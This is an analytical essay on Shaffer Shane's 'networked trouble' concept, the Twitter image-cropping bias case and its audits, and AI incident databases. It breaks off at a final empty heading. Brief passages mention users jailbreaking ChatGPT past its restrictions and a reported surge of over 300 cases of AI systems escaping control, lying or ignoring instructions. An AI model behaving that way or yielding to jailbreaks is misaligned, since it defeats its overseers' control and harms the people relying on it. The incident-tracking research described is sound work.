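# Tommy Shaffer Shane's "networked trouble" and AI incident databases

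## What the 2023 paper argues and what it says about incident databases

"Networked trouble" is a term from the social study of technology for one way people turn an algorithm's bad behaviour into a public controversy. Tommy Shaffer Shane, then in the digital humanities department at King's College London, introduced it in 2023. Somebody works out how to make an algorithm misbehave in plain view and posts the result. Other people copy the method, journalists pick it up, and eventually the company that runs the algorithm feels it has to respond. The term rests on a more general claim that people make AI incidents rather than simply finding them, so a system can treat people badly for years without producing anything Shaffer Shane would call an incident.

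He made the argument in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2023), a six-page piece published online in the journal *Big Data & Society* in November 2023. A copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv the following year. The journal fairly labels the piece a commentary. Shaffer Shane reads one case closely (Twitter's image-cropping algorithm), draws three hypotheses from it and asks other researchers to take them further. He has no dataset and does not test the hypotheses. The piece belongs to a special theme on AI controversies. According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), an announcement from the Fribourg institute where one of the theme's editors works, the editors want to study AI's public life both as a process of democratisation and as something that may limit participation. Shaffer Shane is also interested in participation. He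 wants to know how members of the public get a say in AI systems they did not design, which is a different concern from keeping good accident records.

### Two meanings of "incident"

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of AI systems causing harm or nearly causing it. Editors at one, the AI Incident Database (AIID), gather news stories and other public sources about an event and write a short standard record that links them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another, the AI Incidents Monitor.

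*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gave the AIID's definition of an incident as "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The current editors' manual, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), adds that the harm may fall on people, property or the environment. It also gives editors a working test for "implicated", which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

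The OECD's 2024 definition, which the blog beSpacific quotes in full, is longer. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard".

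Shaffer Shane defines an incident as an example of AI going wrong in deployment and "acquiring political capacities to alter the way that ...". By political capacities he means, roughly, the power to gather a public around the problem and so force a company to act. Neither of the other definitions includes anything like this political element.

Suppose a firm's hiring software unlawfully marks down older applicants and nobody finds out. Under the OECD's wording, this is still an incident because the software violates people's rights. The AIID could not record it because its editors work from what Atherton and McGregor call "publicly documented allegations," and nobody has made one. If one rejected applicant then told her story to a local newspaper and nothing further came of it, the AIID could open a record. For Shaffer Shane, there would still be no incident, or at most the raw material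 for one.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue" or a product error. But if a screenshot of that answer embarrassed the company into retraining the chatbot, it would still seem to meet Shaffer Shane's definition.

As late as July 2025, the field had no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so Shaffer Shane was not breaking with a settled usage. But the choice of definition matters because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, it standardises which events people recognise as incidents. A researcher using the OECD's definition looks for harms, while one using Shaffer Shane's looks for controversies and asks how they came about.

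### Trouble, and how people make it

The theory starts from *Troublesome Encounters with Algorithms that go Beyond Computational Processes*, a 2021 essay that Meunier, Gray and Ricci wrote for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They proposed the term "algorithm trouble" for everyday encounters in which an algorithm appears to its users as unexpected, failing or wrong. To find such encounters, they searched Twitter, Instagram and Facebook for hashtags like #algorithmfail. They found varied cases, including a user's channel that Facebook had mistaken for a restaurant, a gun lobby group recommended to someone who posted about suicide awareness, and translations that paired "he" with "clever" and "she" with "beautiful".

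They preferred "trouble" to "bug" because the word also covers the confusion and distress of the person affected. Trouble, as they use the word, may also require people to rethink how they want to live with the technology, whereas a bug only needs to be fixed.

Shaffer Shane adopts this double sense. He argues that an incident requires both a malfunction and people who are troubled by it, and he thinks the second requirement gives a public its power over a company. He also writes that trouble "is not found, but *made*", which shifts attention from users who stumble on a failure to users who set out to produce one and show it to others.

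The step is a little smaller than he suggests, since the 2021 essay already includes people who tested something. One example is Kabir Ali, a teenager whose video went viral after he searched Google's images for "three black teenagers", got mostly mug shots, and compared them with the wholesome pictures that came up for "three white teenagers". The essay doesn't explain how such a demonstration works, and Shaffer Shane turns to two older bodies of thought for an explanation.

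The first is the sociology of Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people keep ordinary social life going. People follow most social rules without noticing them, so a researcher can't discover the rules by asking about them. Garfinkel's solution was to break them. A student playing noughts and crosses might put a mark on the line between two squares, and the opponent's confusion would reveal a rule that neither player had ever needed to state. Sociologists often call these exercises "breaching experiments", although *The Continuity of Garfinkel's Approach* (2024) describes them as mainly teaching devices, meant to show students practices that are "seen but unnoticed". Shaffer Shane quotes Garfinkel's instruction to begin with familiar scenes and ask "what can be done to make trouble".

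Garfinkel made trouble to learn, while the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed is interested in people who make trouble to change something. Shaffer Shane reads her book *Living a Feminist Life* (2017) as turning Garfinkel's method into a political tactic. He finds three techniques in the book and makes each into a question that researchers can ask about an AI incident.

The troublemaker first points out structures that some people run into and others do not see. Ahmed gives a good example in *Feminism and Fragility* (2016), a lecture she drew from the book. She had interviewed a diversity officer at a university that had formally decided that every member of an appointment panel must have diversity training. The officer's colleagues went on acting as if three trained members were enough, and when she offered to show them the minutes, they looked at her as if she were saying something stupid. Only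 the officer, who was trying to get the policy applied, could tell that something was blocking it. Algorithms are a natural place to look for such structures, since most users of a platform never think about the software that sorts or crops what they see. The question is then how people point out features of an algorithm that were previously invisible.

The next technique is to focus everyone's attention on the same thing, which Shaffer Shane calls a shared orientation. His example is a sexist joke. People are laughing at the punchline when someone objects, and everyone becomes uncomfortably aware of the sexism. They need not agree about it, but in his words they "agree on the points on which they disagree". Ahmed's lecture tells a version of this scene in the first person. Her friends are laughing, and she joins in before she has heard the joke. Then she takes in the words, finds them offensive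 and stops laughing, which is enough to break the mood. For an AI incident, the question is how people who may never meet come to focus on the same algorithm and the same feature of it.

The last technique is to frame something as harmful. A breakdown in one of Garfinkel's exercises only has to show how social life holds together, whereas Ahmed's troublemaker wants the people present to see a wrong that needs putting right. The matching question is how people present an algorithm's behaviour as a harm rather than a quirk or a joke.

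One complication in this use of Ahmed is that the troublemakers in her own writing often fail, or succeed at the wrong thing. In a passage of the book that Scroll.in excerpted, she recalls a dinner at which her sister's partner spoke offensively about Aboriginal people. When she answered him, he went silent and left his food untouched. The next morning her mother rang, having heard that Ahmed had put him off his meal. Everyone at the table did end up with a shared orientation, but it was towards Ahmed. As she puts it, "When you expose a problem you pose a problem." Similarly, the public could decide that the person testing an algorithm is the problem, because they think the test was rigged or the tester wanted attention. Shaffer Shane's three questions do not cover this possibility, and a researcher who used them would do well to add it.

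The other complication is that the word "made" can suggest the incident was invented. Ahmed takes up the same suspicion in *Feminist Killjoys (And Other Willful Subjects)*, where she asks whether the feminist who objects brings bad feeling into a room or exposes bad feeling that was already there under the cheerfulness. She plainly favours the second answer. Applied to algorithms, this means that the bias can be real and long-standing even though people had to build the incident. Shaffer Shane's argument doesn't require him to deny that the bias can exist before the incident does, and he treats people's records of an algorithm's behaviour as evidence.

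### The research agenda

The proposal uses two further terms, *format* and *inscription*, the second of which Shaffer Shane borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A format is a way of interacting with an algorithm that others can copy and adapt, such as a particular kind of test image. An inscription is a record of what the algorithm did, typically a screenshot, that still makes sense when someone moves it from a social media post to a newspaper. Shaffer Shane asks researchers to study past incidents to find out how formats arise online and how they come to produce inscriptions that people read as convincing evidence of harm. This would mean reconstructing who came up with the format, what others changed when they copied it, and which pictures reached the company.

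The agenda has a design weakness. If an incident is by definition a failure that gained the power to change something, then a study of past incidents includes only the failures that succeeded in this way. It can describe the formats that worked, but it cannot show that they worked because of their format, since that would require a comparison with tests that were just as easy to copy but changed nothing.

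There are other possible explanations, too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people and institutions responded to incidents recorded in the AIID, found that the likelihood of a response depends heavily on context, including who built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. It also treats cases that lack an expected controversy as equally informative. Shaffer Shane's agenda needs such cases for comparison, and these come from an incident database.

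He closes by proposing that the algorithm is itself a participant in the effort to change or remove it, perhaps even an "ally". This does not require the algorithm to intend anything. A critic can say that a system is biased, but the persuasive evidence is the system's own output, which the critic cannot produce alone. Somebody supplies the input, the algorithm produces the incriminating result, and the two together make the inscription.

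Shaffer Shane thinks the point matters for institutions that try to involve the public in AI, because much of this activity now happens outside the exercises they manage. He gives the example of users who "jailbreak" ChatGPT by getting round its restrictions to make it produce objectionable text. He also asks for more attention to the conditions under which algorithms can make trouble for companies. One such condition must be public access to the system. Anyone with an account could post a picture to Twitter and see how the software cropped it, but the public has no similar way to test a credit-scoring model inside a bank.

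### The one mention of a database

The commentary offers little support for reading it as an attack on AI incident databases, as readers sometimes do. Its one mention of the AIID is in an early sentence about how common and influential incidents have become. Shaffer Shane writes there that initiatives such as the AIID have documented thousands of incidents, that critics have used incidents to question the design and logic of algorithms, and that this has often succeeded in putting pressure on companies. The tone is neutral, if anything appreciative.

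His figure of "thousands" is imprecise. In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues showed slightly over 400 incidents in the AIID and more than 2,000 reports about them, so "thousands" fits the reports better, unless he was also counting other collections. He also mixes the two meanings of the word, since an incident can be recorded in the AIID without evidence that anyone gained the power to change anything.

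Shaffer Shane comes closest to criticizing incident databases in his research agenda, where he wants researchers to stop treating "bugs" as "technical accidents that are simply found". He names no database there, and the description would fit the AIID badly. The AIID includes deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an incident record is "an editorial synthesis" of allegations and that they have to decide its boundaries.

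Shaffer Shane also does not argue in the 2023 commentary that databases distort harm by dividing it into separate events. He explicitly criticised incident databases in a 2026 paper. In 2022, before the commentary came out, the AIID's own editors, McGregor and colleagues, called its event-based definition "eventy" and introduced a separate category of "issues" for risks that had not yet caused harm.

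The writers Shaffer Shane builds on see value in collecting incidents. Meunier and colleagues describe hashtags that gather algorithm trouble as complementing the AIID, and they cite Ahmed in support. In *Living a Feminist Life*, she recommends listing troubling incidents together so that readers can notice what they have in common and begin to see "a series as a structure" in events that had seemed isolated.

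## The Twitter image-cropping case

Shaffer Shane's example is Twitter's automated image cropping. When someone posted a photograph too tall or too wide for the timeline, Twitter showed a cropped preview, and readers had to click to see the rest. From 2018 an algorithm chose which part appeared in the preview. In September 2020 users began posting pictures in which it seemed to favor white faces over Black ones, and by May 2021 Twitter had largely stopped using it.

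### How the algorithm chose what to show

Twitter had earlier used face detection to crop pictures, but that software was prone to errors, according to *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*, a CNN story carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. The replacement predicted saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Its model was trained on records of where people looked in images.

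Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's own study, set out the steps. The software lays a grid over the picture, and the model gives every point on the grid a saliency score. The software then takes the single highest-scoring point and trims either the height or the width so that this point stays in the frame. (If the left and right halves score almost the same, it just crops to the centre.)

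No step in this procedure identifies anyone's race. But because only the top score counts, a face that scores slightly lower than another can be cropped out entirely. The same picture always produces the same crop, so everyone who uploads it sees the same face.

### The "horrible experiment"

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise his colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture so that the two men changed sides, and the preview still showed only him.

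The next day Tony Arcieri, an American programmer, announced "a horrible experiment" and asked whether the algorithm would pick Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, or former president Barack Obama. He attached two very tall images, each with the two men at opposite ends and a long white gap between them. McConnell was at the top of one and Obama at the top of the other, but both previews showed McConnell. The post had more than 76,000 retweets when PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) appeared two days later.

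People then varied the experiment to test other explanations. Some suggested that the algorithm favoured McConnell's red tie, so Arcieri changed the ties, but the crop still showed McConnell. When he inverted the colours, it showed Obama. Another user found a photograph of Obama with a higher-contrast smile, and with that photograph the crop showed Obama in either position. People soon repeated the experiment with subjects other than politicians. Shaffer Shane includes an example with two characters from *The Simpsons*, and *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) reports others that used dogs.

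Liz Kelley of Twitter's communications team replied on 20 September. She thanked the testers and said that the company had found no racial or gender bias before releasing the model, but clearly had more analysis to do. The Guardian reported this as an apology, and The Irish Times ran the same story as *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*. When the German broadcaster DW repeated the test with the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, and then with the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, the preview unexpectedly hid the white man both times, according to *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020).

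In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), published on 1 October, Twitter admitted a potential for harm and promised to rely less on automatic cropping. It began testing uncropped previews on phones in March 2021 and gave them to all its phone users in May. Twitter explained the change on 19 May in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), a post by Rumman Chowdhury, a director on its machine-learning ethics team. She concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

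Shaffer Shane slightly oversimplifies this ending. He writes that Twitter announced the change "soon after" the viral tweet, but the final decision took eight months. He also writes that the company disavowed the use of any algorithm to crop images. In May 2021 the old algorithm was still cropping pictures on Twitter's website and in tweets with several images, although the company told CNN that it planned to remove it from the website within months. On phones, Twitter still automatically cropped extremely long images to the centre. For a picture like Arcieri's, the preview would presumably show the white gap.

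### The three hypotheses

Shaffer Shane uses this case to answer each of the questions he took from Ahmed about how people point at an algorithm, come to focus on it together, and present it as harmful. He offers the answers as hypotheses about networked trouble in general.

He explains the algorithm's visibility by proposing that networked trouble relies on *the networking of media and audiences*. Arcieri's followers shared his tweet with their own followers, some added their own versions, and journalists put screenshots in articles for readers who might never have seen the original. This made the algorithm visible to people without Arcieri having to gather them in a room and point at it.

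The *format* kept this scattered audience on one subject. It consisted of two long pictures with a face at each end and a preview with room for only one face. It was easy to copy, and anyone could swap in new faces, so jokes and serious accusations could use the same layout. Shaffer Shane also thinks presenting it as a "test" helped, because technology companies use that word themselves.

Madland's picture had made much the same point a day earlier, and he too had swapped the faces, but a screenshot of a private video call gave strangers less to experiment with. This contrast shouldn't carry much weight, though, because Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), who collected thousands of tweets about the case for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, trace the uproar to Madland's thread.

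The remaining hypothesis is about *inscriptions* that can convincingly and durably present an algorithm's behaviour as harmful. Arcieri's previews still made sense in a news article, and they made it easy to conclude simply that the algorithm was racist, without considering the people, data and design decisions behind it. Shaffer Shane thinks this simplicity is part of why the tweet had political force. He also describes the format as demonstrating the algorithm's bias, but doesn't ask how much two pictures could demonstrate.

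### What two pictures could prove

Swapping the faces was good experimental design. An algorithm that favoured the top or bottom of an image would have shown McConnell once and Obama once. Twitter's algorithm showed McConnell both times, so position alone cannot explain the result.

Chance could still explain it. Software that picked a face at random would choose McConnell twice one time in four (1/2 × 1/2), too often for most scientists to accept the result as proof.

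The evidence is even weaker because the algorithm does not pick at random. One of the two photographs contains the higher-scoring point, and the algorithm will usually pick that photograph wherever it is placed. The second image therefore nearly repeats the first, and the experiment amounts to a single comparison between one photograph of McConnell and one of Obama. An algorithm with no racial preference would still have to pick one, and across many such pairs it would pick the white man about half the time.

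The follow-up tests narrowed down the possible causes somewhat. Changing the ties made clothing a less likely cause. Inverting the colours is harder to interpret because it made Obama's face the paler of the two, so the crop's selection of him fits a preference for either light skin or some pattern of contrast. The new smile is more informative because a different photograph of the same man produced the opposite result. Race therefore cannot have been the whole explanation, although it may have been part of it.

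Shen and colleagues point out that a single example is enough to show some algorithmic harms. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, the harm was clear without checking how often it did the same to white people. A cropping bias, by contrast, only appears when somebody compares many pictures. Arcieri's format made the bias seem visible at a glance, which helps to explain why the tweet spread so well and why it was weak evidence of bias.

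### What the audits found

Yee and colleagues made the comparison on a large scale, using photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also lists people's gender and ethnic group. For each pair of groups, they picked one photograph at random from each group, joined the two photographs side by side and recorded which person had the top-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair of groups. Without bias, each group should have the top-scoring point half the time.

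The cropping algorithm favored white people in 54% of comparisons with Black people (52% among men and 57% among women). The preference for women over men was larger, at 58%. Sampling error was about one percentage point, but that accounts only for random selection within this collection of photographs, and a different collection might give a different result.

The study also gives some reason to suspect that contrast between skin and background affected the results. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair first, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the unequal result.

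Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane stayed closer to the viral tweet in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. They rebuilt Arcieri's layout at its exact size of 583 by 3,000 pixels, with a white block in the middle. They used neutral portraits from the Chicago Faces Dataset, an academic collection whose volunteers had stated their own race and gender. In 500 images for each pairing, the crop kept the white man 294 times and the Black man 206 times, and the white woman 409 times and the Black woman 91 times.

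| Share of comparisons won by the white face | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White man against Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman against Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White woman against Black man | 64% | 90% |
| All white–Black pairings | 54% | 70% |

On these figures, the bias was about five times as large in the viral layout as in Twitter's own study (20 points away from an even split, against 4). But Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as the algorithm's true level of bias. They found that changing one property of the images, such as the lighting, background or proportions, could transform the results, and that anyone who wanted a particular answer could exploit this. In one informal example, cited by Yee and colleagues, a Twitter user ran 92 trials with faces from the same Chicago collection on a plain white background, and the algorithm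 favoured the Black faces.

The results also varied by company. On the rebuilt images, Apple's model selected the Black man over the white man 363 times out of 500. On Arcieri's own picture, Google's cropper would have shown Obama, while Apple's model would have focused on McConnell's red tie.

The audits therefore support a modest version of the viral claim. Averaged over many photographs, the algorithm favoured white faces, slightly in Twitter's study and strongly in the reconstruction, but it did not reliably crop out Black people. In Twitter's study, it chose a white man over a Black man 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased algorithm. At that rate, DW's two results are unsurprising, and Arcieri's result was almost as likely without the bias as with it, so the audits don't establish why the algorithm chose McConnell.

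The tweet was, however, an excellent reason to run a proper test. Before release, Twitter had run only 200 trials for each pair of groups. A sample that small has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and would miss a four-point bias roughly four times in five. The company's statement that it had found no bias was probably true, but its test was too small to show that there was none.

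Users' examples also led Prabhu and colleagues to a failure that Twitter's more general sample mostly missed. Some users had complained that the algorithm cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Twitter checked 100 pictures of men and 100 of women and found that only about three in each hundred were cropped away from the head. Prabhu and colleagues noticed that the pictures people complained about tended to be full-length red-carpet photographs with logos in the background. They gathered 336 such photographs of women and found that the crop centred on the body in 138 (41%). The algorithm had usually fixed on a logo or an accessory.

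Twitter later published the cropping code and held a public competition to find further biases. By August 2021, researchers had found that the algorithm also tended to ignore people with white or grey hair, people in headscarves and wheelchair users (Collier, 2021, *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, NBC).

### Did networked trouble cause the change?

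Twitter's statements leave little doubt that users' posts prompted the review, but it is less clear that the evidence in those posts decided the outcome. Chowdhury wrote that even a perfectly even-handed algorithm would have worried the company, because people could not choose how to present themselves. Arcieri's pictures led the company to re-examine the algorithm, but they had no bearing on this argument, which does not depend on racial bias.

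It is even harder to say whether the format and the inscription were why this case succeeded. Shaffer Shane has only one case, and his definition of an incident excludes the failures he would need for comparison. Many equally clever formats may have failed in the same year. If so, a good format might still be necessary, but it would explain very little about why this one worked.

The best reply is that he wrote a commentary to propose hypotheses, and a single vivid case is a good place to find them. He is also fairly careful, writing at one point that networked trouble "may require" a format. This seems enough to defend the hypotheses, but not his larger claim that incidents like this one are a significant means of participating in AI, because that claim depends partly on how often the method works.

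Some relevant failures were already on record. Shen and colleagues and Li and colleagues had studied "user-driven" or "everyday" audits, in which ordinary users test a system without an expert in charge. Shaffer Shane cites neither study, though both came out before his. Neither was designed to test his three hypotheses, and they too cover mostly prominent cases, but their comparisons are relevant to all three.

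The closest thing to a control is an earlier complaint about the same algorithm. In January 2019 a Twitter user noticed that the preview for a news article had cropped off the heads of two women but not those of two men. The user had a similar number of followers to Madland, but hardly anyone joined in and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues suggest that the complaint lacked the imitation and remixing that helped the racial test spread, which is close to Shaffer Shane's point about formats. They also suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racism by September 2020. They don't settle which explanation is right, and two cases aren't enough to do so.

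Portrait AI, an app that redraws selfies as old European paintings, shows that a format and inscriptions are not enough to produce trouble. From 2020, users complained that it made people of colour look white. Anyone could repeat the test, and Li and colleagues collected 1,440 tweets and classed 72.5% of them as evidence. But the posts were spread over 20 months, few journalists wrote about them, and no celebrity took up the complaint. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, but had not released it when the study was published. This fits the hypothesis that trouble needs a networked audience.

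The Apple Card case fits the idea of a format less well. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days, although it later found no unlawful discrimination. There was no easy test to copy, since a couple would have to be married and both apply for credit. Only 3.65% of the tweets contained evidence, and about 85% passed on news and other information. If any comparison that others can repeat counts as a format, then "compare your limit with your spouse's" is one, but the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

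Even in the cropping case, most people who took part did not run a test. Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets from 10,160 people and used software to sort the tweets by role. About 69% were mainly emotional reactions, and under 10% contributed evidence. The collection is incomplete (its total of 10,926 retweets is far below PetaPixel's count for Arcieri's tweet alone), and the researchers analysed only the tweets' text, not their pictures. Still, the format seems to have led most participants to react rather than investigate.

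A company can also change its system without much public controversy. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category on Booking.com discovered that the site still scored it 2.5 out of 10. They had no way to talk to one another on the site, so they complained in their hotel reviews, and the press took little notice. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1, and Shen and colleagues think this was probably an indirect result of the complaints. Yelp faced much more publicity when business owners accused it of hiding good reviews unless they bought advertising. The owners filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but they never proved the bias and the suits failed.

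## What AI incident databases record and leave out

The AI Incident Database's record of the cropping controversy, *Incident 103*, consists mainly of a one-sentence description, a date, some standard labels and links to four reports. It leaves out most of what interested Shaffer Shane about the case. Whether that is a fault depends on what such a record is for.

### How the AIID makes a record

Anyone can propose an entry by filling in a public web form with a link to a news story or another public source. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, most submitters send in a single report, while a handful have sent in hundreds. The most active are current or former editors.

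An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, and Atherton and McGregor note that the AI Incident Database (AIID) does not rule on every factual claim. The AIID calls its acceptance criteria "adaptive", meaning that the rule set in the editors' guide keeps growing. McGregor, its founder, wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the project was still constantly refining the criteria after eight years.

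If the report qualifies, the editor either adds it to an existing incident or opens a new one, so 50 articles about one car crash should produce one incident with 50 reports. Incident 103 links a news story from September 2020, a Wired article about Twitter's own study, Chowdhury's announcement, and an Engadget story about the competition to find more biases. The labels list Twitter as the system's developer and deployer, and its non-white and non-male users among those allegedly harmed. Software added more labels, which classify the case as unintentional discrimination.

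When the same system later fails in the same way, the AIID can group the new case under the first as a "variant". A variant doesn't require an outside news report, so it could in principle include the kind of evidence users produced when they copied Arcieri's test, but Incident 103 lists no variants.

The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed Incident 1697 as its newest entry in September 2026, with report number 7977. These are serial numbers, so the database may hold slightly fewer incidents and reports.

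### How AIM collects news

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) finds incidents in news coverage rather than relying on submissions. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, explains that a commercial service called Event Registry monitors news around the world, groups stories into incidents and classifies the harms automatically. In 2024, AIM took each incident's headline and summary from the story whose publisher had the most web traffic. Newer entries can include a summary and an explanation of why the event counts, both generated by AI. The OECD showed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly eleven times the AIID's highest incident number.

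Such a total may mean little, because AIM can file a story about hundreds of cases as one incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, a single entry from August 2026, summarises a news story about more than 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. The figure came from the Loss of Control Observatory, the monitoring project that Shaffer Shane later led.

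Grouping those 300 cases in one entry isn't quite a mistake by the OECD's definition, since an incident can be a "series of events", but anyone who adds up AIM's entries will count them as one. The automated reasoning is also shaky, since it mentions injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure, while the entry's labels list the harms as "public interest" and "psychological".

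### A criticism the 2023 argument makes possible

The 2023 commentary suggests a criticism of such records that Shaffer Shane did not make himself. If people make incidents over time, by testing, copying and persuading, then editors who file each incident as a single event are choosing where to divide a continuing process. The database's totals will partly measure how much attention each failure attracted, and its records will tend to omit the people who drew that attention.

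Incident 103 illustrates the problem with boundaries. Twitter's algorithm had been choosing crops since 2018, and a user had complained about it in January 2019, so if an incident is a harmful event, this one presumably began well before September 2020. The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates it to 18 September 2020, the day of Madland's thread. Although the AIID defines incidents by harm, its editors dated this one from when it became a controversy, which is closer to Shaffer Shane's sense of "incident". The record also extends to the 2021 competition, which exposed biases that the entry's title does not mention.

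The AIID's editors know they draw these boundaries themselves. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that were hard to fit to their own rules. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to officials wrongly accusing families of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors opened a single record for the whole scandal, though they could have opened one for every family.

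Widely used systems raise a similar difficulty. If a chatbot has millions of users, even a rare error can affect thousands of them, and an editor has to decide how many incidents to count. Some harms may have no identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer, but the AIID includes it because it may have harmed society.

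Paeth and colleagues mention Meunier and colleagues' "trouble" as a broader alternative to definitions based on harm, but keep their own definition. They treat boundaries as a practical problem for editors to manage, which somewhat weakens the criticism. The risk is greater for outsiders who download the data and count the rows.

### What the counts measure

*From Incidents to Insights* warns that the AIID is not a representative sample of AI harms. Journalists prefer to cover surprising or controversial events, and submitters send the database only a very small fraction of what journalists publish, almost all of it in English.

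The number of reports attached to an incident is no better as a measure of public interest. It ranged from 1 to 58 in March 2025, but one prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Incident 103, the cropping case, has four reports, none of which is from PetaPixel, CNN, The Guardian or DW, although all of them covered it.

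Ledford encountered the effects of news coverage when trying to use both databases to study harm to workers. AIM's filter for entries that affect workers returned 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports, for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents, and Ledford judged that 57 of them were about AI's effects on work.

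The tenfold difference between these totals is a poor measure of how well each database finds harm to workers. AIM labelled 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats, whereas Ledford removed speculative harms from the AIID set. The AIID total of 57 also depends on the search terms chosen. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, and the search would have missed any incident whose reports used other words.

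The more important finding is that reporters could frame the same evidence differently, and labour was often only a background theme. When Amazon's experimental hiring tool discriminated against women, some stories blamed sexist training data, while another wrongly presented such software as better than human judgment. An incident might count as a labour issue only because one journalist had treated it as one. Ledford also suspects that heavy coverage of events like the Hollywood strikes makes entertainment workers look more exposed to AI than they are.

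### Who gets credit, and who responds

The description of Incident 103 says that "researchers" revealed the bias, "prompting the company to stop its use on mobile platform." Madland was a PhD student, so the word may include him, but it hardly describes Arcieri or the many people who copied his test. The entry has standard fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but none for the people who exposed the problem.

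Some of this history is in the linked reports. The Wired article names Madland in its opening sentence, and Chowdhury's post acknowledges feedback from people on Twitter. Someone who analyses only the descriptions and labels of 1,700 incidents, without following the links, will probably not learn that users were involved.

*From Incidents to Insights* shows how much a researcher can learn from the reports. In 2023 AIID editors began tagging reports as "responses", meaning official public statements from a system's developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but only five met the definition. Many of the others recorded what victims, campaigners and lawmakers had done.

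The best example, with 21 tagged reports, is a case at a New Jersey high school where students allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The researchers used its reports to follow a parent's letter to other parents, the school's reaction, a police investigation and a 14-year-old student's campaign for new laws. This is close to the kind of history that Shaffer Shane wanted researchers to reconstruct, and the editors had collected part of it by applying their tag too loosely.

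In the study, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. The researchers suggest that people who had nobody to hold responsible pressed for new laws instead.

That explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on loose tagging and only about 14 incidents (29% of 48). If it is right, public trouble can arise without an identifiable company to target. Even when there is one, its response may be limited. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, whereas it opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

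### Does prevention excuse the omissions?

Defenders can reply that the databases serve a different purpose, which is to prevent future incidents. McGregor began work on the AIID in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. He modelled it on aviation, which became safer by systematically studying past accidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* likewise gives prevention as the main goal of incident analysis. An engineer designing a cropping tool needs to know that saliency software can favour some faces over others, but has little use for the history of a meme.

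This defence would be stronger if the AIID did more to prevent failures. *From Incidents to Insights* agrees with earlier critics that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. The five official responses did not supply that detail either. Incident 103 is unusually well documented because Twitter published a technical study, which few companies do.

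The AIID is therefore weak at the task that would justify its omissions. Its summaries leave out social history, but the reports it links to cover that history rather well. The criticism drawn from the 2023 commentary is fair for the summaries and totals, but much less so for the archived reports.

### Shaffer Shane's later positions

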